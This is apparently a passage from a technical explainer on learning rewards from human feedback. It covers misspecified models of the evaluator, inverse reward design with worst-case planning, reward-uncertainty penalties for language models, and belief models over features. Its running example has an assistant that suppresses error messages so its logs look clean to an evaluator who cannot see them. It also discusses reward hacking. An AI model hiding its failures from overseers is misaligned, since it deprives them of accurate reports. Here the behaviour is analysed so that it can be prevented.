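σ(−β × (−G(s) + G(s′))) = σ(β × (G(s) − G(s′)))

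Every method in this field requires β to be positive. This is an assumption about people that no amount of feedback could establish, because someone with the opposite values and a β of −0.2 gives exactly the same answers as someone with the true values and a β of 0.2.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative assumptions* and don't think the situation is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree, so they must share some assumptions that go beyond simplicity. In one of their examples, Alice has a poker hand that only one unlikely holding would beat, but Bob is betting with great confidence. She calls his bet. She might want the money and trust the odds, or she might be in love with Bob, trust his confidence, and want to flatter him by losing. These explanations give her different beliefs and desires but lead to the same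 move. Looking at how she reached her decision could help, but only if we knew what the steps in her head represented.

A modest assumption is sometimes enough to identify the right policy, even if it leaves the human's exact belief open. In the NumPy example, the second explanation implies that she values a successful installation 3 points more when it produces verbose output. A designer might be willing to assume that she has no use for that output. A quiet success must then be worth at least 5, so her belief is at most 0.125 and the quiet installation is at least as good as the verbose one. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions will be enough in general, but they haven't shown this.

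### Learning biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn how a person plans. They assumed that she plans the same way in similar environments, which they admit is a strong assumption, because people may have special rules of thumb for different tasks. To rule out reversed preferences, they added one of two further assumptions.

In one version, the learner knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. It trains a network to predict her behaviour from those known rewards. It then keeps the network fixed and searches for the rewards that would make the network reproduce her behaviour in the other tasks. In the other version, the learner knows none of the rewards but assumes she acts close to optimally. It fits the network and the rewards together, while pulling the network towards optimal planning.

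The demonstrators were simulated agents in a grid. They included naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, agents that were overconfident or underconfident that their moves would succeed, and an agent that saw only nearby rewards. Learning the planner could lead to better inferences than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was only an approximate planner, and its inaccuracy harmed the inferences far more than learning the bias helped them, even in the easier version with known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, it would be better to combine learning with what is already known about human biases.

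The version with known rewards suggests a way to measure a belief matrix. The designer could tell people exactly how much each outcome is worth, pay them accordingly, and have them choose between logs. The designer could then calculate their beliefs from these choices, using the same arithmetic as with full observations. This only helps if people read logs the same way when they return to judging by their own values, which again assumes that people plan alike in similar tasks.

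### What a wrong model costs

Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner with a wrong model of the person can infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand. The question is how wrong the model has to be for this to happen.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared the damage from irrationality itself with the damage from ignoring it. When the learner knew exactly how a simulated person was irrational, the irrationality sometimes made her rewards harder to infer and sometimes easier. Irrationality can help because an evaluator's mistakes on close calls reveal how far apart the outcomes are. When the learner wrongly assumed the Boltzmann formula, the damage was much greater than any difference between kinds of irrationality.

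In one example, a short-sighted person in a grid walks to a reward at the bottom because she can't see as far as the one at the top. A learner that assumes she saw both infers that the reward at the bottom can't be much smaller than the one at the top. A naive reward learner makes essentially the same mistake when it assumes that an evaluator saw an error message they couldn't see.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which mistakes are harmless. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from what people do instead of from their comparisons. They call a model robust to a mistake if a learner with unlimited data still ends up with a reward function as good as the true one. This means either that both reward functions have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

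| Assumed model | Mistakes that preserve the best policies | Mistakes that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes a best action | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if she still takes the best actions most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on the bonus |

The Boltzmann model does well by the looser standard. The person's choices can be noisy in almost any pattern, as long as she takes the best actions more often than any others and takes each of the others at least sometimes.

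This reassurance doesn't apply when an evaluator compares runs. Someone who installs CUDA herself has already taken into account that it may fail, so her most frequent action shows what the assistant should do. An evaluator comparing finished runs only says which outcome is better, and the learner has to weigh the outcomes itself. In the example with the long records, the evaluator favoured the better run in every pair, but the learner still chose the wrong policy because her frequencies were off.

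Skalse and Abate also prove that nearly any model fails if the learner is wrong about how the person discounts the future or how she thinks the environment works. Suppose a person values a reward half as much with each step of delay. She prefers 1 point now to 20 points in five steps' time, because the 20 points are worth only about 0.6 to her now. A learner that uses a discount factor of 0.9 infers that the later reward is less than 1.7 points.

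These results count an inferred reward function as a failure even if its best policy differs only trivially from the true reward's best policy. Skalse and Abate expect that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct policies, but left this open. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines whether small mistakes in the model cause proportionally small errors, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for this in a wide class of models.

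Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, for any data set of actions on a continuous scale, one can invent a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes but whose rewards it gets badly wrong. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and her reward function determines whether she prefers low or high numbers. The data set contains a single pick. If she strongly prefers low numbers, she also has a fixation on a tiny interval around that pick. The interval can be so narrow that the fixation hardly affects her behaviour overall, but it completely changes what the learner should infer about her from the pick. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because somebody would have to design her quirks to fit the data.

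For the reassuring answer, they assume that behaviour responds to rewards in a regular way. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for instance, raising the value of chocolate should never make her switch to vanilla. Then, on average over data sets,

(error in the inferred reward)² ≤ (2/c) × D

where D measures how far the assumed behaviour is from the real behaviour, and c how sharply behaviour responds to a change in the rewards. A better model of the person therefore guarantees a better bound on the error.

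The guarantee can be too loose to be useful in practice. Hong and colleagues also bound D for someone who discounts the future too steeply. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, that bound is 80, whereas a model that assigns equal probability to all four actions is never further than 1.4 from anyone's behaviour.

The factor c also depends on the belief matrix. In the NumPy example, the less likely the evaluator thinks a quiet installation is, the less its value affects her choices. At equal choice probabilities, c is proportional to the square of this belief, so it is 81 times smaller for a belief of 0.1 than for a belief of 0.9. The bound for errors in the belief matrix also gets worse when the belief is low.

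The results of experiments by Hong and colleagues look better than the worst case. In three grids, simulated people either underestimated how often their moves would go astray or were too impatient. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, simulated players misjudged the power of the engines or were still learning to play. In all of these experiments, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward.

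The researchers also collected games from 10 real people, who tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways because they didn't allow for gravity. They trained a program to imitate these players, and gave the learner a series of models that mixed near-optimal play with the imitation. The more imitation a model contained, the more accurate the inferred reward. This is encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad. The models also improved because they contained more of an imitation of the players themselves, whereas a researcher who replaces one wrong theory of human behaviour with another can't be sure the new one is more accurate.

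Evaluators may also get better at their job while the system inferring their reward is observing them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer the rewards of an agent that is still learning to act well. It considers an agent whose average shortfall from the best fixed strategy vanishes over time, and one whose behaviour approaches the Boltzmann formula. For each case, it either proves guarantees for particular inference methods or shows that no guarantee is possible. An evaluator who gradually learns to spot suppressed errors raises a similar problem, except that her beliefs about the logs change as well as her skill at choosing.

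## Inverse reward design and cautious planning

Designers who write a reward function by hand make mistakes too, and a learner can correct for some of them with the same kind of inference. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer programming a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt, so she penalises grass, tests the robot on maps of grass and dirt, and is happy with its behaviour. But her reward function contains no penalty for lava, so when the robot later meets lava, it drives straight through it.

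"Inverse Reward Design" proposes that the robot should treat the reward function the designer wrote, called the *proxy*, as evidence about the true reward. The proxy is good evidence about what she wants on maps like the ones she had in mind, but it is no evidence about lava, because those maps had none.

### The proxy as evidence

The method assumes that returns are linear in features:

G(s) = w·φ(s)

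Here φ(s) lists the amount of each feature in the trajectory s, such as the number of grass cells, and w gives each feature a weight. A sum of state rewards is the special case in which the features count visits to each state.

Write w̃ for the weights in the proxy and w for the true weights. A robot that follows the proxy in the training environment produces certain feature counts on average, φ̃. The true expected return of that behaviour is w·φ̃, and the designer is more likely to write a proxy the higher this number is:

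P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

This is the Boltzmann formula again, with all its weaknesses, applied to the choice of a reward function. By Bayes' rule, the learner's belief about the true weights is then

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

where P(w) is the prior and Z(w) adds up exp(β w·φ) over all the proxies she could have written, with φ the feature counts that each would produce.

Here is a small example of our own. On the training map, the robot can reach the target over four cells of dirt or two cells of grass. Each cell costs 1 point for the time it takes. Grass may carry an extra penalty of 2 per cell, and lava an extra penalty of 10. That makes four possible reward functions, all equally likely beforehand, and the designer picks her proxy from the same four. She penalises grass and leaves lava at zero, so the robot takes the dirt route. With β at 1, and a robot that always takes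 the best route for the reward it is given:

| True extra penalties | Dirt route | Grass route | Probability of her proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass 2, lava 10 | −4 | −6 | 0.44 |
| Grass 2, lava 0 | −4 | −6 | 0.44 |
| Grass 0, lava 10 | −4 | −2 | 0.06 |
| Grass 0, lava 0 | −4 | −2 | 0.06 |

The learner is now 88% sure that she dislikes grass. Its belief that she wants the robot to avoid lava is still 50%, exactly the prior, even though she wrote down a lava penalty of zero. (The prior here treats the two penalties as independent. If the learner started out thinking that people who dislike grass usually dislike lava as well, the evidence about grass would also shift its belief about lava.)

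Asking the designer for more proxies for the same map would not change this. The CUDA example has a similar ambiguity, because no number of comparisons between logs can distinguish the return of a successful installation with suppressed errors from that of one without. The ambiguity about lava does no harm until the robot leaves the training map, but an ambiguity about hidden events can mislead the assistant on the task it was trained on. The remedies also differ, since the designer has to test the robot somewhere with lava and the evaluator has to see more of what happened.

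### The normalising integral

Through Z(w), the inference compares the proxy the designer wrote with the ones she could have written instead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken this to the way people interpret language. If someone tells us that some of the apples are red, we conclude that not all of them are, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all".

Without Z(w), the learner would strongly favour a reward function that raised the returns of both routes equally, although the designer's choice of proxy is no evidence for it. For example, if a reward function also gives 5 points for reaching the target, both returns rise by 5 because both routes reach it, and exp(w·φ̃) becomes 148 times larger. Z(w) grows by the same factor and cancels the effect.

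In the example, Z(w) has four terms. In general, it is an integral over every possible proxy, and finding φ for each proxy requires solving a planning problem to work out how a robot would behave under it. The learner also has to compute Z(w) for each candidate w.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first draws a finite sample of proxies, solves the planning problem for each and adds up the results. They found it helped to include the candidate w in the sample. The second replaces the integral over proxies with one over trajectories:

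Z(w) ≈ (∫ exp(w·φ(s)) ds)^β

This amounts to running ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if the designer had given β demonstrations with average feature counts φ̃. The better she is at designing rewards, the more demonstrations the learner assumes. In the two-route example, this gives the same posterior as the exact calculation.

### Planning for the worst case

The robot now has to act on its uncertainty. Suppose a new map offers a three-cell shortcut, one cell of which is lava, and a detour over ten cells of dirt. A robot that follows the proxy literally values the shortcut at −3 and the detour at −10, so it crosses the lava. With an average lava penalty of 5, the shortcut is worth −8, so a robot that maximises expected return also takes it. Maximising expected return is the same as planning with the average weights, which ignores how widely the possible weights vary.

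Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a sample of weights w₁, w₂, … from the posterior and choose the trajectory whose worst return is highest:

maximise over s: minᵢ wᵢ·φ(s)

If lava is harmful the shortcut is worth −13, so the robot takes the detour.

Planning on average rewards doesn't always lead an agent to take risks, and when it does, planning for the worst case isn't the only alternative. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent infers rewards from demonstrations and then meets a tile whose reward it can't determine. With average rewards, crossing the tile is worth 8.0 and going round is worth 5.2. When the agent subtracts two standard deviations, the value of crossing drops to 2.7, so the agent goes round.

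Worst-case planning has a catch. It compares numbers from different reward functions, and the zero point of a reward function is arbitrary. Suppose the sample in which lava is harmful also gives 20 points for reaching the target:

| Sampled reward function | Lava shortcut | Dirt detour |
|---|---|---|
| Lava harmless | −3 | −10 |
| Lava harmful | −13 | −10 |
| Lava harmful, 20 points for the target | 7 | 10 |

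With the first two rows, the worst cases are −13 for crossing the lava and −10 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. With the first and third rows, they are −3 and −10, so it crosses the lava, even though the detour scores 3 points higher than the lava in the third row, as it does in the second.

To fix this, the planner uses one reference behaviour as a baseline and, under each sampled reward function, subtracts its return from the return of every plan. If the reference is the four-cell dirt route from training, its return is −4 in the first two rows and 16 in the third. The second and third rows then both become −9 for the shortcut and −6 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour either way.

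The choice of reference can change the robot's plan. If the shortcut were the reference, it would score 0 in every row, while the detour would score −7 in the first row, so the robot would cross the lava. In general, a robot that uses one of its options as the reference will pick that option unless another option scores higher under every sample. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three references: the starting state, the average features of the training behaviour, and a measure of the total reward the environment offers. The training behaviour worked best, which they suspect was because their test maps usually allowed the robot to behave similarly. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

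They also compared taking the worst case once for the whole trajectory with taking it separately at each step:

maximise over s: Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(sₜ)

Suppose a route crosses one cell of lava and one of ice. One sampled reward function penalises only lava, by 10, and another penalises only ice, by 10. The worst case for the whole route is −10, but taking the worst case at each step and adding the results gives −20. The stepwise method is more pessimistic than any of the sampled reward functions, but it proved much more robust. It needs only one sample that penalises lava and one that penalises ice, whereas the whole-route method needs a single sample that penalises every danger.

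### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested all this on grid maps they call Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured how often the robot's route touched lava, and compared a robot that followed the proxy literally with robots that used either approximation of Z(w) and planned for the worst case. There were four conditions:

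- **Forgotten penalty.** The robot can recognise lava, but lava never occurs in training.
- **Conflicting sensors.** Two sensors agree about every cell in training. In the test, lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other.
- **Raw observations.** The robot has no lava feature, only 50 numbers describing each cell. The proxy is a linear function fitted to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target, aiming at rewards of 0.1, −0.2 and 1.
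- **Classifier.** A program first labels each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy assigns those same rewards to the labels.

In the first two conditions, the cautious robot reliably avoided the lava, while the literal one did not. When the sensors conflicted, the cautious robot couldn't tell which one the designer had meant to reward, so it headed for a cell that both identified as the target.

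The results with raw observations were similar, which is more impressive because the robot's input had no feature for lava. With 50 numbers per cell and only three kinds of terrain, many weightings produce the same behaviour in training. These weightings give lava different rewards, so some samples from the posterior penalise it heavily.

The classifier condition was much harder for every method. The classifier must give each lava cell a label, and if it labels even one as a target, the literal robot has a reason to go there. The cautious robot also did worse, because its inference started from terrain that the classifier had already labelled.

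No human designed a reward in these experiments, and in the first two conditions the researchers drew the proxy at random. The measure is also one-sided, since a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. The experiments show that the method avoids unfamiliar terrain, but they don't show how much useful work the robot gives up to do so.

### Where the reward applies and what happened

Inverse reward design and the belief-aware learner use almost the same mathematics. If returns are linear in features, an evaluator values a log o at

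Σₛ B(s | o) w·φ(s) = w·φ_B(o)

where φ_B(o) is the average feature count she believes lies behind the log. In both methods, then, a person chooses between options, each option stands for a list of average feature counts, and the learner infers the weights. The methods differ in where the counts come from:

| | Inverse reward design | Belief-aware comparison learning |
|---|---|---|
| The person chooses | A reward function to write | The better of two logs |
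| The counts describe | What the robot would do in the environments she has in mind | What she thinks the AI did |
| The learner must know | Which environments those are | Her belief matrix |

One method models the designer's beliefs about where the reward will be used, and the other models the evaluator's beliefs about what happened. Some theories of proxy rewards model neither. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for instance, assumes that once the true reward is fixed, the proxy is independent of the environment the agent faces.

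A wrong idea of the designer's environments does the same kind of damage as a wrong belief matrix. Suppose the learner mistakenly thinks the designer also tried her proxy on the map with the lava shortcut. It would conclude that she watched the robot cross the lava and approved, and the probability it assigns to lava being harmful would fall from 50% to under 5%. A planner that looked at the worst of 10 samples would then have a 63% chance of drawing none in which lava is harmful. With 100 samples, that chance would be 1%. The robot's caution therefore depends partly on the number of samples drawn.

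Cautious planning can also help a belief-aware learner that is left with several feedback-compatible return functions. In the version of the NumPy example where stopping after Python has its own reward and the evaluator's belief in a quiet installation is 0.1, her feedback fitted three pairs of values equally well. If the installation works half the time and verbose output costs 1 point, the average returns are:

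| Value of quiet NumPy and of stopping | Try quietly | Try verbosely | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and −1 (true) | 3 | 2.5 | −1 |
| −12 and 1 | −6 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 24 and −3 | 12 | 2.5 | −3 |
| Worst case | −6 | 2.5 | −3 |

The three rows give the same value to every run that the evaluator can identify from its log, so they already share a baseline. The cautious choice is the verbose installation, which scores half a point below the best option. This is overjustification by the earlier definition, although the assistant gives up that half point to resolve the learner's uncertainty rather than the evaluator's suspicions.

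### What the method takes for granted

The proxy provides no evidence about lava, so the robot's treatment of it depends only on the prior. If the prior in the example had capped the lava penalty at 5, the shortcut's worst case would have been −8, and the robot would have crossed the lava. So someone has to choose a prior wide enough to cover dangers nobody has thought of.

The feature set limits the method in a similar way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot described terrain by its colour values, probably no linear function of those values would come close to the true reward. The posterior would then cover only wrong reward functions.

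A wide prior makes the robot overly cautious. It avoids lava because lava is unfamiliar, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that it would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason. In the example, adding the possibility that crossing the strange cell earns 10 points would not change the robot's plan, because the worst case would still be −13. They expect the posterior's main use to be deciding when to ask the designer a question.

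The most doubtful assumption seems to be that the proxy works well in training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines systems in which a language model writes reward functions, trains a policy on each, and revises them. In one round on a button-pressing task for a robot arm, the best of eight reward functions produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. So a single attempt at a reward function is weak evidence of what its designer wants. Trial and error helps, but it optimises whatever the designer uses to judge the result.

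Two of the researchers also rated videos of the trained robots. Of 67 policies for simulated humanoids, 9 earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. Another policy, for scratching a patient's itch, scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The study is small and its two raters were not independent, but a robot flailing across the floor is easy to recognise as unnatural.

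The force on the arm is hard to see in a video. A designer who watches the video and approves is in the same position as an evaluator reading a clean log. Inverse reward design would take her approval as evidence that strong pressure is harmless. Cautious planning wouldn't help, because strong pressure did occur in training, so the posterior would be confident and wrong about it. A learner could combine the two methods by replacing φ̃, the features of what the robot did in training, with the features of what the designer thought it did. It would then need the designer's belief matrix as well as her environments.

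*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) uses diagnostics meant to catch bad proxies earlier, by flagging likely faults while a language model is still refining the reward. Its checks based on task success raise false alarms on locomotion tasks, which have no clear line between success and failure.

### Getting more out of the designer

Some ambiguities remain because the designer reports only her final choice. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which Alice wants an assistant to buy plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her proxy reward penalises price and layovers, but she has forgotten about overnight flights. The assistant picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop, so she considers the job done. The training set contains some overnight flights, but none is the best choice under her proxy, so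 we can't infer from the proxy how much she minds them.

In Mindermann and colleagues' method, the learner asks the designer to choose between reward functions. For example, it might offer her two that both ignore layovers, where one would lead it to buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. If she picks the second, the learner finds out that she dislikes flying overnight. Because she chooses from a short list, Z(w) is just a sum over that list. In tests with simulated designers, asking as few as five questions with small sets of options led to better behaviour in new environments than full inverse reward design. The method still can't infer the weight of a feature that never occurs in training, so it doesn't solve the lava problem.

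The learner has to change the environment to do that. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program that searches a large collection of environments for the one where a new proxy reward would give the most information about the true reward. It then asks the designer to write a reward that works there. Fourteen robotics experts from He and Dragan's institution used the program to design rewards for a simulated car changing lanes. The car broke fewer rules, such as those against collisions and leaving the road, with these rewards than with rewards designed when the program proposed random or crowded scenes. Some of the most useful scenes looked easy, and in some the car narrowly missed another vehicle without breaking any rule. The program can only propose environments from its collection, so it can't propose one with lava if the collection has none.

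Designers may also find it easier to write a separate proxy for each environment. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, combine these by multiplying the likelihoods:

P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(w̃ₙ | w, Mₙ)

where Mᵢ is the environment for which she wrote w̃ᵢ. They tested this with 30 people on grid maps and 60 people on a simulated robot arm. On average, separate proxies took 51.4% less time than a single reward for all environments, and the robot fell short of the best return in new environments by 69.8% less. The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five features. With all five present, writing a separate proxy was as hard as writing a joint one.

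Unlike the Lavaland experiments, the grid study also had human participants. When they wrote one reward for all the maps, treating it as evidence about the true reward led to better results than following it literally. But Ratner and colleagues showed participants the path the robot should take, so the study tests whether people can put a known goal into numbers, which is easier than working out what they want. The robot also planned with the average of the posterior, so cautious planning did not cause these gains.

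Multiplying likelihoods works poorly when the proxies conflict. In *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Any reward function that explains what she says makes her behaviour very improbable, and vice versa, so the product is tiny everywhere and the posterior is likely to be useless. Their method simulates a mixture of the behaviours that the two rewards lead to, then infers reward functions that would explain the mixture. They prove that a robot planning with any of these does at least as well, in true return, as it would with the worse of the two original rewards.

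One of their tests shows the drawback of this. One reward gives 3 points for cake, the other gives 3 for toast, and both give 1 for pasta. The robot can make flour into dough, which cake and toast need, but pasta needs the flour itself. If at least one of the rewards is right, the robot should make dough and then wait to find out which reward that is. But if each reward may be wrong about any single food, Alice might want neither cake nor toast, and the robot should save the flour. The robot makes the dough under their main method and saves the flour under a more cautious variant. No method can do both, so someone has to decide how much to trust the sources.

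### Caution in language models

Recent work on language models has taken up the cautious planning more than the model of the designer. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites inverse reward design as background and develops ways of hedging against a flawed reward model when choosing between answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) has the program generate N answers and pick the one with the highest value of

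score − λ × uncertainty

where the uncertainty is meant to be large for answers unlike those the model usually gives.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several such rules are versions of one formula. If r is the uncertain reward of an answer, the policy should be trained on

−λ ln E[exp(−r/λ)]

where E is the average over the possible rewards and λ controls how closely the new policy has to stay to the old one. Applied to the lava shortcut, with equal chances of −3 and −13, this gives −8, the plain average, when λ is very large. It gives −9.2 when λ is 10, −10.2 when λ is 5, and approaches the worst case of −13 as λ goes to zero. With the detour at −10, the robot would switch to the detour somewhere between 10 and 5.

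Like worst-case planning, this formula needs a common baseline. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) similarly penalises answers whose internal features stray from those of a model trained on demonstrations, in directions where that model's features rarely vary. It measures the distance from a reference point.

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, come closer to inferring the reward. They learn a reward over a few features of an answer by training a program to distinguish expert demonstrations from the model's own answers. This resembles how Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn a proxy into imaginary demonstrations, except that here the demonstrations are real.

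The evidence that caution works is mixed. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward wherever an ensemble of models disagrees or human ratings vary widely, and reports 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking on grid maps. But *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that cautious training, which keeps a language model close to its starting point, can make reward hacking worse when the model later learns from new answers.

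All of these penalties depend on the learner having some sign that it may be wrong, and an evaluator who can't see suppressed errors doesn't provide one. In the CUDA example, every naive learner with enough data infers that hiding the error makes a run 2 points better. An ensemble of such learners would agree, so the penalty for disagreement would be zero and the cautious policy would hide the error too.

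## Modelling beliefs about features instead of whole trajectories

A run of 20 steps with 10 possible states at each step has 10²⁰ possible trajectories, and every row of the belief matrix would need a probability for each of them. People don't keep track of so many probabilities. Someone who reviews a program forms a few opinions, perhaps that it works, is rather slow, and probably has no security holes. Lang and Forré build their theory on such opinions, which they model as beliefs about *features*, the properties of a trajectory that the evaluator cares about.

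Beliefs about features can also capture a mistake that beliefs about trajectories can't. Suppose a reviewer reads every line of a program, overlooks a security hole, and approves the program. Her approval is based on a false belief about one of the program's features. But she knows exactly which program she read, so her row of the belief matrix has a 1 in the right column and a 0 everywhere else. According to the matrix, she has made no mistake, and a naive learner would be right to take her approval at face value.

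### The four parts of a belief model

A *human belief model* in Lang and Forré's sense has four parts:

- a list of features
- the true strengths λ(s), which say how much of each feature the trajectory s contains
- the believed strengths ε(s), which say how much of each feature the evaluator thinks it contains, after looking at whatever she gets to see of it
- the set V of weightings that the learner considers possible, where a weighting w says how much one unit of each feature is worth to her

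The true return and the apparent return are then

G(s) = w·λ(s)

G_obs(s) = w·ε(s)

where the dot means multiplying each strength by its weight and adding up the results. She chooses between two runs by putting the difference in apparent return into the usual sigmoid. The same weights appear in both lines, so she can be wrong about what a run contains, but not about how much she values it. This is what lets a learner work out w from her mistaken judgements and then apply it to the facts.

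As in inverse reward design, additive rewards are the special case in which the features count (discounted) visits to each state and the weights are the rewards. Take the clean log in the CUDA example, with a suspicion of 0.5 and r at 1. If the assistant stopped after the drivers, it visited the start and the drivers state once each and the end state twice. If it hid a failure, it visited the start, the drivers state, the hidden failure and the end once each. On average, the evaluator believes in one start, one drivers state, half a hidden failure and one and a half end states, and their rewards add up to

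0 + 1 + 0.5 × (−6) + 1.5 × 0 = −2

This is the value she gave the clean log before. Because the return is a weighted sum, the learner needs only the averages, regardless of which distribution over trajectories they came from or whether there was one. The evaluator may even believe in a combination of features that no trajectory has. For example, she may believe that a sorting program is both as short and as fast as she would like when no such program exists.

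At the other extreme, every trajectory could be its own feature. Each feature's weight is then the trajectory's return, and the believed strengths are a row of the original belief matrix. Between these extremes, a feature can describe a trajectory as a whole. Adding up rewards for separate examples could not represent the preferences of the reader who wanted one example from medicine and one from law, in either order, but "covers both fields" can be a feature with its own weight.

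### Four stories and four weights

In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator's feedback on four children's stories determines four weights (−2, 2, 1 and −1). The features and strengths below are made up to show how such a calculation works. Comparisons show only differences in apparent return, so the evaluator also compares each story with a blank page, which has none of the features and is worth 0.

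| Story | Violence | Humour | Moral | Hard words | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirates | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Talking dog | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Honest miller | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Siege | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

Writing v, h, m and d for the four weights, the learner has four equations:

v + 2h = 2

h + m = 3

2m + d = 1

v + 2d = −4

The first three equations give v = 2 − 2h, m = 3 − h and d = 2h − 5. Putting these into the fourth gives 2h − 8 = −4, so h is 2. The other weights are then −2 for violence, 1 for a moral and −1 for hard words.

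The strengths in the table are what she believes them to be. Suppose she skimmed the pirate story, and its violence is really 3. The story is then worth 3 × (−2) + 2 × 2 = −2 to her, though she rated it at 2. A learner given her beliefs still infers all four weights correctly, and applying them to the true strengths gives the story's correct value of −2.

A naive learner assumes that she noticed all the violence, so its first equation is 3v + 2h = 2. It infers weights of −0.4 for violence, 1.6 for humour, 1.4 for a moral and −1.8 for hard words. Because she skimmed one story, all four weights have shifted, and the one for violence is only a fifth of its true size. A story with a violence of 3 and a humour of 1 is worth −4 to her, but the learner values it at 0.4, so it would write that story rather than nothing.

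### When the evaluator never notices a feature

Lang and Forré also consider an AI that writes code containing a vulnerability the evaluator doesn't detect. In a small version of this example, again with our own numbers, the evaluator gives a weight of 3 to whether a block of code works and −8 to whether it has a vulnerability. An empty file is worth 0. She looks at a calculator, which is fine, and an image viewer, which has a vulnerability she misses.

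| Block | True strengths (works, vulnerable) | Believed strengths | Apparent return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Image viewer | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 3 | −5 |

Her feedback determines that working code is worth 3, but it doesn't determine the weight of a vulnerability, because she doesn't believe she has seen one. A weight of −8, 0 or 8 would produce the same feedback, but the image viewer would be worth −5, 3 or 11 respectively.

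The general formula for this ambiguity is

Λ(ker E ∩ V)

E maps a weighting to the apparent returns it implies, and Λ maps it to the true returns. The *kernel* of E, written ker E, is the set of all changes to the weights that leave every apparent return unchanged. Intersecting ker E with V removes the changes the learner has ruled out in advance, and applying Λ to the remaining changes gives their effect on the true returns. In the example, ker E contains every change to the vulnerability weight alone. These changes don't affect the calculator's true return, but they can change the image viewer's by any amount.

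A model is *complete* when this ambiguity is zero. By Lang and Forré's Theorem 2.11, it suffices that the believed strengths *span* the true ones, meaning that one can build the true strengths of any trajectory by adding and subtracting multiples of believed strengths. The reason is short. If

λ(s) = c₁ε(s₁) + c₂ε(s₂) + …

then multiplying both sides by w gives

G(s) = c₁G_obs(s₁) + c₂G_obs(s₂) + …

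and everything on the right comes from her feedback. The learner can therefore calculate the true return of s even if she is completely wrong about s, provided her beliefs about other trajectories supply the missing pieces.

Lang and Forré's repair for the coding example is to add one block in which the evaluator does notice a vulnerability. Say it is a forgotten test page that does nothing useful and runs any command a visitor types. She sees the problem at once, so her believed strengths are 0 and 1, and she values the page at −8. The image viewer's true strengths are those she believed in for the calculator plus those she believed in for the test page:

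(1, 1) = (1, 0) + (0, 1)

Its true return is therefore 3 − 8 = −5. She never has to find the flaw in the image viewer, but the learner's model has to include both the flaw and the fact that she doesn't know about it.

She needn't be certain about the test page either. If she thought some working block had only a 10% chance of containing a vulnerability, she would value the block at 3 − 0.8 = 2.2, and the learner could still work out the weight of −8. But an error of 0.1 in the measured value would become an error of 1 in the weight, just as a low belief in a quiet installation magnified errors in the NumPy example. And if she disliked the test page partly because it looked amateurish, a model without a feature for that would attribute all her dislike to the vulnerability.

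### A model that can stand in for hers

So far we have assumed that the learner is given the features the evaluator uses. In practice we don't have a list of these features, and people probably couldn't write one if we asked. Lang and Forré show that the learner can use a different belief model, provided it *covers* the true one.

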